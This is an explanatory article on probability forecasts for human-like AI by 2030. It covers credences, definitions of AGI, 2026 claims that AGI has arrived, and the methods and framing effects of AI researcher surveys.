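# Probability estimates for human-like AI by 2030, and how to judge a single-number forecast

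## What does a 25 percent chance of human-like AI by 2030 assert?

Human-like AI is an everyday phrase for artificial intelligence that matches people across most mental work, regardless of its appearance. There is no agreed test for it. Researchers more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, though sources define that level differently. Since nobody can say for certain when such a system will arrive, people who study the question usually give a probability and a year, such as a 25 percent chance by 2030. These forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters, prediction markets, statistical models and individual writers.

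Three forecasts from 2026 differ widely on the year by which AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving. The blogger Scott Alexander gave 2027 in *My AI Opinions* (2026). The combined forecast of users answering *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2029 as of February, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The AI experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 2039, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

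The same disagreement appears when the forecasts are compared for a single year. Alexander gives 50 percent by 2034 and the Metaculus crowd gives 50 percent by 2033. A straight line between each forecast's published points puts Alexander at roughly 36 percent by 2030 and the crowd at roughly 31 percent. The LEAP experts reach 25 percent only in 2039, so they must be below 25 percent in 2030.

### A probability for something that happens once

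The frequency interpretation defines probability as how often an outcome occurs over many trials, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. It has trouble with single events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Human-like AI by 2030 is also a single event, so its frequency will be 0 or 1 rather than 25 percent.

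One could count similar cases instead, but then one has to decide which cases are similar. The encyclopedia's example is its author's chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, which presumably have different survival rates. For AI, the candidates might be technologies that experts once expected within five years, past five-year stretches of AI research, or general-purpose inventions such as electricity. Each would give its own rate, and nothing about AI determines which one is right.

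Even weather forecasts confuse people on this point, though they refer to a fairly natural class of days. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what the phrase in their title means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like these. A majority chose that reading only in New York. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred to think that it would rain for 30 percent of the time. An AI forecaster can't clear up the confusion by giving a similar frequency, because there is no set of comparable cases to count.

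The AI forecaster can offer a credence, which is a degree of belief written as a probability. Philosophers have long linked credences to bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if human-like AI exists by the end of 2030 and nothing otherwise. A person whose credence is 25 percent regards $25 as the fair price. The buyer would either win $75 or lose $25, which is odds of 3 to 1. The expected gain is 0.25 × $75 − 0.75 × $25 = 0, so the person should be equally willing to buy or sell. At the same price, somebody at 40 percent would expect to make $15 by buying the ticket, and somebody at 10 percent would expect to make $15 by selling it.

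The betting definition has faults if taken literally. People may bet in ways that hide what they think. The event may also change what the winnings are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who bet that the world would end at the solar eclipse of August 1999, with a payout of a million pounds if it did. A bet on human-like AI could have a milder form of this problem if the AI's arrival upended the economy in which the winner would spend the $75. The usual fix is to define the credence as the price a person considers fair for the bet, whether or not they place it.

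There may also be no single fair price. Someone might buy the ticket at $15 or less, sell it at $35 or more, and do neither at prices in between, in which case "25 percent" is the middle of a vague range. Published figures can also be rounded. Alexander says he rounds a related number, his probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He puts it a few points above 20 percent if there is no pause in AI development and a few points below if there may be one, and he reports 20 for both.

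The classic argument that credences must be consistent with one another, even if they are only opinions, uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one as fair but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial. The agent will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, or $1.02 in all, but exactly one bet will pay out, so the agent will lose 2 cents.

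The same trick works on deadlines. Suppose somebody gives human-like AI a 25 percent chance by 2030 but only 20 percent by 2040. They will pay $25 for a ticket worth $100 if the AI arrives by 2030, and they will sell for $20 a ticket worth $100 if it arrives by 2040, so they start $5 down. If the AI arrives by 2030, the two $100 payments cancel. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, neither ticket pays. If it arrives in between, they owe $100 and collect nothing. They lose at least $5 whatever happens. Nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something the claim implies. *The Dutch Book Arguments* illustrates this rule with sea levels, which cannot rise by over two metres without rising by over one.

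A companion theorem shows that a person whose credences obey the rules of probability is safe from any such book. This guarantee is weak, because someone who gives human-like AI by 2030 a 1 percent chance and someone who gives it 99 percent can both be coherent. Deciding which of them to believe requires evidence about AI or a forecaster's record, such as whether about a quarter of the things they gave 25 percent happened. That check uses frequency to test the forecaster, not to define what the forecast means.

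### What a complete forecast contains

A complete forecast includes the event, the deadline, the person or group whose belief it is, the date they stated it, and the conditions they assumed. Here are the three forecasts from 2026 with those parts filled in.

| | Alexander | Metaculus crowd | LEAP experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | Over half the panel agrees that AGI exists, by a definition based on outperforming professionals in non-physical work |
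| 25% by | 2027 | 2029 | 2039 |
| Whose belief | One person's | A combined forecast | The median expert's |
| Stated | June 2026 | February 2026 | April–May 2026 |
| Conditions | No nuclear war or similar catastrophe, no international pause on AI research | None | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The event needs the most careful definition. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, uses "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term. Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and the bet needed an arbiter. With AI, it is easy to confuse what a system can do with what people use it for. Alexander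 thinks it as likely as not that ten years or more will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, so his 25 percent is no reason to expect mass unemployment in 2027.

"By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. In December 2026 the first reading leaves about 37 months and the second about 49. The ambiguity matters most for short deadlines. Alexander wrote "by 2027" in June 2026, which left either half a year or a year and a half; presumably he meant the longer period. For 2030 the difference is probably a few percentage points. To convert one group's forecast of about 28 percent by 2030 into a date for 25 percent, 80,000 Hours moved back one year, to 2029.

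The date of the statement matters because forecasters revise their estimates in both directions. In 2020, the Metaculus median was 50 years away. It then moved much closer, but over the year to February 2026 the dates for both 25 percent and 50 percent probability moved two years later. An undated reference to a Metaculus forecast of "25 percent by 2027" may therefore be an accurate quotation from early 2025 that is now out of date.

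Conditions can do a surprising amount of work. Alexander sets aside the possibility of an international pause, yet elsewhere in the same post he puts about 40 percent on the United States and China agreeing to a well-designed one before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. Much of that 40 percent may fall after AGI has arrived, so the effect on his 2027 figure could be small. It should be larger for his later dates. For LEAP one can do the arithmetic. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that the event happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying gives 0.80 × 0.25, or 20 percent by 2039 with no condition attached. (This is approximate, since the two medians need not belong to the same expert.)

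### One point on a curve

A forecaster with a credence for 2030 presumably has one for every other year too. A chart showing, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by the end of that year is called a cumulative distribution. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. Typically it starts near zero, climbs fastest in the years when the forecaster thinks arrival is most likely, and then flattens. It may flatten below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

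A reader can find a percentile by starting at a probability on the vertical axis, moving across to the curve, and then dropping down to a year. Starting at 25 percent gives the 25th percentile, the year by which the event is 25 percent likely, and starting at 50 percent gives the median. "25 percent by 2030" is a single point on the curve, and many different curves pass through it.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both give a 25 percent chance of human-like AI by the end of 2030. Ruth thinks AI is progressing steadily toward human level and is unsure only how long it will take. She gives 50 percent by 2033, 75 percent by 2038 and 90 percent by 2045. Omar thinks current methods will either get there within a few years or stall, and that if they stall, getting there will require an idea nobody has had yet. His probability rises slowly after 2030, to 28 percent by 2033, 35 percent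 by 2045 and 50 percent only by 2070.

Ruth and Omar would accept the same bets on whether human-like AI arrives by 2030, and the outcome could not show which of them had the better view. But their forecasts for later years differ greatly. If 2030 ends without human-like AI and neither has learned anything else, Ruth will put the chance of its arriving in the next three years at one in three, because she had placed 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points on 2031 to 2033. Omar will put it at 4 percent.

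Published forecasts can have similar dates for a 25 percent chance but very different medians. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 25 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans by the early 2030s, according to 80,000 Hours. The Metaculus crowd's 25 percent date was 2029, only a few years earlier. But the researchers' median was 2047 and the crowd's was 2033, a gap of 14 years. Part of that gap comes from the different events and survey dates, but a reader who compared only the 25 percent dates would miss most of it.

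The median also differs from the most likely year. Alexander's median is 2034, but his single most likely scenario puts AGI in 2031. The yearly probability in his forecast is highest in the next few years and then declines slowly, with a quarter of the total still beyond 2045. That long tail makes his median later than his most likely year.

### One person, an average, or a share of votes

A 25 percent figure from a group may be one member's credence, the average of all members' credences, or the share of members who answered "yes" when asked whether human-like AI will exist by 2030.

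An average doesn't show how much a group's members disagree. If 100 experts all say 25 percent, the mean is 25 percent. The mean is also 25 percent if 60 of them say 5 percent and 40 say 55 percent, even though nobody gave an estimate close to 25 percent and the median (the middle answer) is 5 percent. Real groups disagree a lot. 80,000 Hours notes that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some answers were within the next few years and others were hundreds of years away.

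A share of votes can differ even more from a probability. If 100 experts all hold a credence of 25 percent and answer yes or no according to which they think more likely, they will all say no, and the share of yes votes will be zero. If 25 experts are at 55 percent and 75 are at 45, a quarter will say yes, although the average credence of all 100 is 47.5 percent. Vote share and probability can also be confused in election forecasts. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, works through an example in which a candidate with a forecast vote share of 52 percent, and a standard error of 2 points, has about an 84 percent chance of winning the most votes.

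Professionals make this mistake as well. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" over two slower scenarios as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected. The two numbers can easily differ. A member who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent, and who expects 90 percent of colleagues to pick that scenario if it happens and 10 percent to pick it if it doesn't, should forecast a share of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 percent. Some members probably did answer with their own probability of rapid progress, which is how most people would read the question, but we can't tell how many from the published figure.

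## What would count as human-like AI?

People have defined human-like AI by how well it converses, how it scores on sets of tests, what mental abilities it has and which jobs it can do. AI could meet some of these definitions years before others, so a forecast means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

### The main definitions

The oldest test for human-like AI is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Forecasters now tend to use long, adversarial versions, in which the judges know what to look for and the human participants try to help them. One such version requires at least half the judges to rate the machine as more human than at least 20 percent of the people taking part.

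Metaculus has two AGI questions that combine a Turing test with other tasks, and they are easy to confuse. The weaker one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, needs a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
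- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages (an older wording also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data)
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

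The Metaculus forecasts given earlier are for the stronger question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of that question, lists the full conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio. It must control a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also score at least 75 percent in every subject of a large question-and-answer dataset, with an average of 90 percent, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

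Other definitions are based on mental abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a definition with no numerical threshold. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* summarises a finer scale published by DeepMind researchers. "Competent AGI" outperforms half of the people skilled at a task, across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" outperforms 90 percent.

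Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this approach into a score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a standard theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

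The remaining definitions are about work. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". LEAP's definition is much more exact. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, based on 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

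AI Impacts uses two definitions in its surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

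An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for something easier to achieve, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses both meanings.

| Definition | Human standard | How much | Physical work | Cost limit |
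| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weaker | Typical college-educated person | Four set tests | No | None |
| Metaculus, stronger | At least some people can do each task | Four set tests | Yes, a model car | None |
| Minimal AGI | Typical person | The usual cognitive tasks | No | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | All ten abilities | No | None |
| OpenAI's Charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | None |
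| LEAP | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | No | 5 times human cost |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Yes | Below human cost |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Below human cost |

### Where the definitions differ

It matters which humans AI is compared with because, as Todd points out, employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly selected people. An AI that knew as much law as the average adult would be no use as a lawyer. Some forecasters set a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile and compare AI with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

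A definition that requires AI to do "every" task is also much harder to meet than one that requires "most", because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. A system that excelled at nearly everything but couldn't remember last week might do most tasks and still fail the "every" definition. An overall score can hide this kind of weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent on their scale and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten component scores. They also accept that weighting the components equally is just one of several reasonable choices.

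LEAP's definition and HLMI also differ on physical work and cost. An AI that did office work perfectly but couldn't do physical work could satisfy LEAP's definition without counting as HLMI. An AI that did everything a person can do, at three times the price, would be cheap enough for LEAP's definition but too expensive for HLMI.

Most of the definitions are vague about reliability. The weaker Metaculus question requires a system to pass a Turing test "reliably", while the stronger one requires only a single success. The difference would matter to employers, because a system that gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time will complete a ten-step job without error only about 60 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

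Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Capability existence*: a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment*: people use that ability in widely available products or workflows.
- *Societal transformation*: AI measurably changes productivity, employment, security or international politics on a large scale.

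HLMI and FAOL belong to the capability stage. LEAP's definition goes slightly further because it requires the system to be on sale. Transformative AI, which changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, belongs to the last stage.

The gaps between stages could be long. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that AI will take as long as electricity did. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and they could both be right.

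### What each added condition does to the probability

Adding a condition to a forecast or moving its deadline earlier can never raise its probability. Suppose a forecaster called Lena starts with an easy definition, adds conditions until it is close to LEAP's, and then adds a requirement for physical work. All the numbers here are invented.

| By the end of 2030, a system exists that... | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of everything so far |
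| --- | --- | --- |
| beats the typical professional at most non-physical tasks | 60% | 60% |
| beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 60% | 36% |
| costs no more than 5 times a human worker | 80% | 29% |
| is on sale | 90% | 26% |
| can also do physical jobs as well as people | 25% | 6.5% |

Lena could honestly give 60 percent, 26 percent or 6.5 percent on the same day as her probability for "human-like AI by 2030". Someone who heard only the 60 and 6.5 percent figures would think they came from people with opposite views of AI.

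The middle column has to contain conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each condition if all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying separate estimates would be a mistake. If Lena, thinking about robots alone, gives a 7 percent chance that AI will be able to do physical jobs as well as people by the end of 2030, multiplying 26 percent by 7 percent gives 1.8 percent, less than a third of the figure in the table. That calculation treats office work and physical work as unrelated. But if robots can do every physical job by 2030, AI research has probably gone extremely well, and AI can probably do the office jobs too.

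The error grows with the number of conditions. If ten independent conditions each have an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 11 percent. If the ten conditions instead depend on the same breakthrough and hold or fail together, the chance is 80 percent.

Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. The first system to beat top professionals might use an enormous amount of computing power on every task, so learning that such a system exists should make a forecaster less confident that it is cheap.

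### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people in the industry think AGI already exists. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck in *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

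Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the reply of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the same complaint about both executives. (Forrester is no happier with Marcus. He has set ten requirements for AGI in a bet, and it thinks several of them look more like superintelligence.)

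Huang had made the claim before. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentioned it in April, when the best models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a new test of learning in unfamiliar games. So Huang's definition of AGI doesn't require a high score on that test.

OpenAI's own definition is a natural place to start. GPT-6 Astra is certainly more autonomous than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for Sol. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step business process, it more than doubled Sol's score, but only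 to 41.4 percent.

Outside testers found less improvement. Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra also fell in the firm's rankings for workplace tasks from 44 occupations. None of these reports includes a human score on the same tasks, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms people at any particular job. Still, a system that fails more than half the workflows in a test is unlikely to outperform people at most economically valuable work, especially if that includes jobs such as nursing and building.

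The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues should suit Astra better, since it leaves out physical work and specialised job skills. The definition's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any score for Astra is a guess. Astra would surely do well in mathematics, because it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level problems.

Its reasoning also looks strong. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a game with no instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports a top score of 99.9 percent. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Those results came from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7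 percent.

Astra would probably lose the most marks on memory. Long-term memory storage, as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, is closer to learning something on Monday and still knowing it a month later than to keeping track of a game. They regard feeding a model huge amounts of text at once as a workaround for lacking that ability, and would presumably say the same of preserved reasoning. If Astra scored 0 for storage, as GPT-5 did, its total could not exceed 90 percent. It would lose further marks for inventing facts. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for Sol, though Astra's rate was only 4.2 percent in OpenAI's internal tests, as Live Science reports.

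ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

AI has come closest to meeting the conditions of the weaker Metaculus question. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as met in February 2026, with only the Atari game left. But he credited them to three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), and the question requires one system to meet all four. A model trained on much of the internet would probably also have exceeded the older limit on SAT exams in the training data.

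### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

People who disagree about AGI dates may mostly be talking about different things. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, has said that AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (Nolan, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). The two Metaculus questions support this view. They attract a similar number of forecasters, yet their median dates were about three years apart in one 2026 snapshot. In planning exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants also recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

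Sarma and colleagues agree that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement, but they argue that a lot remains even when everyone uses the same definition. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

Answers to a more precise question from LEAP support them. In 2025 the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81 percent or more, and another quarter said 30 percent or less. Possible disagreement about how much human help to allow seems unlikely to explain this gap of 51 percentage points.

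The best-known evidence that definitions matter is also weaker than it looks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two events are nearly the same. Much of the gap probably comes from how the survey asked the questions rather than from the difference in definitions.

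## What do surveys of AI researchers say about 2030, and why does one survey give several answers?

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers across all groups were a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. No such machine existed in 2022, an outcome the median answer had put at 90 percent.

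Most of the survey figures quoted today come from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has had four rounds since 2016. The 2023 round implies about an 18 percent chance that by the end of 2030 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a chance below 10 percent that they will be able to do every occupation by then. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same answers give lower figures, in one case 0 percent.

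### Four rounds since 2016

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI conferences and journals, rather than picking experts by reputation. It used two of these venues in the 2016 and 2022 rounds and has used six since. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 percent, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. It offers respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders.

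The most recent round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different questions and to different wordings of the same question, so no one sees every question. Because the assignment is random, the groups given each wording should have similar beliefs on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording.

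The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, every task) and of full automation of labor (FAOL, every occupation). The respondent numbers for the earlier rounds come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the 2024 results.

| Round | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
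| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sources give the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as either 2059 or 2060. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, used 2059 in a preliminary report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, uses 2060.

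The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which machine learning researchers also gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every task that people do now by 2060. So the lack of movement was probably real and not a result of who happened to respond to AI Impacts' surveys.

The date then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 16 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT launched during that period. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues it invited people from, which might have changed the result, but respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Grace and colleagues also found that the change among people who answered the same version of the question was far too large to be chance.

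The dates for FAOL have been less steady. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Even in the large 2023 round, only 774 people answered this question, and many gave dates centuries away, so a modest change in opinion can move the combined date by decades. The plain median answers are easier to follow. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 expected a 10 percent chance of FAOL after 50 years and a 50 percent chance after 100. In 2023 the figures were 40 and 70 years.

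### Every task or every occupation?

The gap between the two columns is hard to defend, since doing every task should include doing every job. In 2023, people AI Impacts asked about tasks gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, while those it asked about occupations gave less than 20 percent by the same year. The two groups were different people, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups can't really have had such different expectations about AI.

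Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. One is that only respondents to the task question read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Leaving this out could make the occupation question's dates somewhat later, though people would have to expect a lot of disruption for it to explain a gap of 69 years.

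The questions that came before the occupation question seem more important. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. Having just thought about such a job, they were likely to give a late date for "all occupations", whereas someone reading "every task" may think of typical tasks and forget the difficult ones. If so, the occupation answers could be the more careful ones, even though people quote them less.

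Some evidence supports the shorter forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years implied by the 2023 answers about tasks than to the 93 years for occupations. This projection assumes no acceleration, though most respondents thought their field had sped up. But it is for the median area, and AI can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, so it can't settle which forecast is right.

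People who cite the survey mostly avoid this problem by leaving one answer out. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 round, found evidence that the task dates have been far more widely reported than the occupation dates. Grace also left one answer out in her 2022 report, though she described her headline figure as biased for that reason. This matters for a reader interested in 2030 because the task dates are also earlier than the occupation dates.

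### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks for each forecast in two ways. Half the respondents are given fixed years and estimate probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 10 years. The other half are given fixed probabilities and estimate dates, such as the number of years until HLMI is 10 percent likely. Each person answers in the same format throughout the survey.

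Adamczewski reports the following raw answers about HLMI from October 2023. Fifteen percent of respondents gave answers at or below the 15th percentile, and 15 percent gave answers at or above the 85th.

| What respondents had to supply | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
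| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |

People who gave dates expected HLMI much sooner than people who gave probabilities. Their median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years. The median person who gave probabilities put the chance at 30 percent in 20 years and reached 50 percent only at 40 years. A 10 percent chance was also closer for people who gave dates, at 5 years instead of 10. When Grace and colleagues combined all the answers in each format, the 50 percent date was 17 years away for people who gave dates and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities.

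This framing effect appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, and it affects questions about single jobs as well as questions about all human work. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2043. Among respondents who instead supplied the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent named 2043 or an earlier year.

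One plausible cause is that each question format makes different answers easy to give. When the question gives three years and asks for probabilities, someone who thinks HLMI will never exist can type 0 percent three times. When it gives probabilities and asks for years, the same person has to say when HLMI will become 90 percent likely, and might type 100 years because it sounds like a long time. A few people instead type enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer to 457,000 years.

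AI Impacts' published dates combine answers from the two question formats. That is a reasonable compromise, since nobody knows which format gets closer to what people believe, but it means that the 2047 date depends partly on giving each format to half of the sample. The framing effect is also a good reason to doubt that respondents already have a settled probability in mind. Many probably make up a number on the spot, influenced by the form of the question.

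The trend remains despite this effect. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Suppose a respondent gives the median answers in the date format: a 10 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2043 and 90 percent by 2073. Estimating this person's probability for 2030 requires drawing a curve through those points. AI Impacts also needs curves because it has to put dates and probabilities in the same form before combining them, and because "within 10 years" refers to a different calendar year in every round.

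AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can be made to pass through any two of a respondent's points, but usually not through all three. AI Impacts therefore chooses the curve with the smallest total squared error. If the respondent's three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the curve gives q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the same years, it minimises

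(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)².

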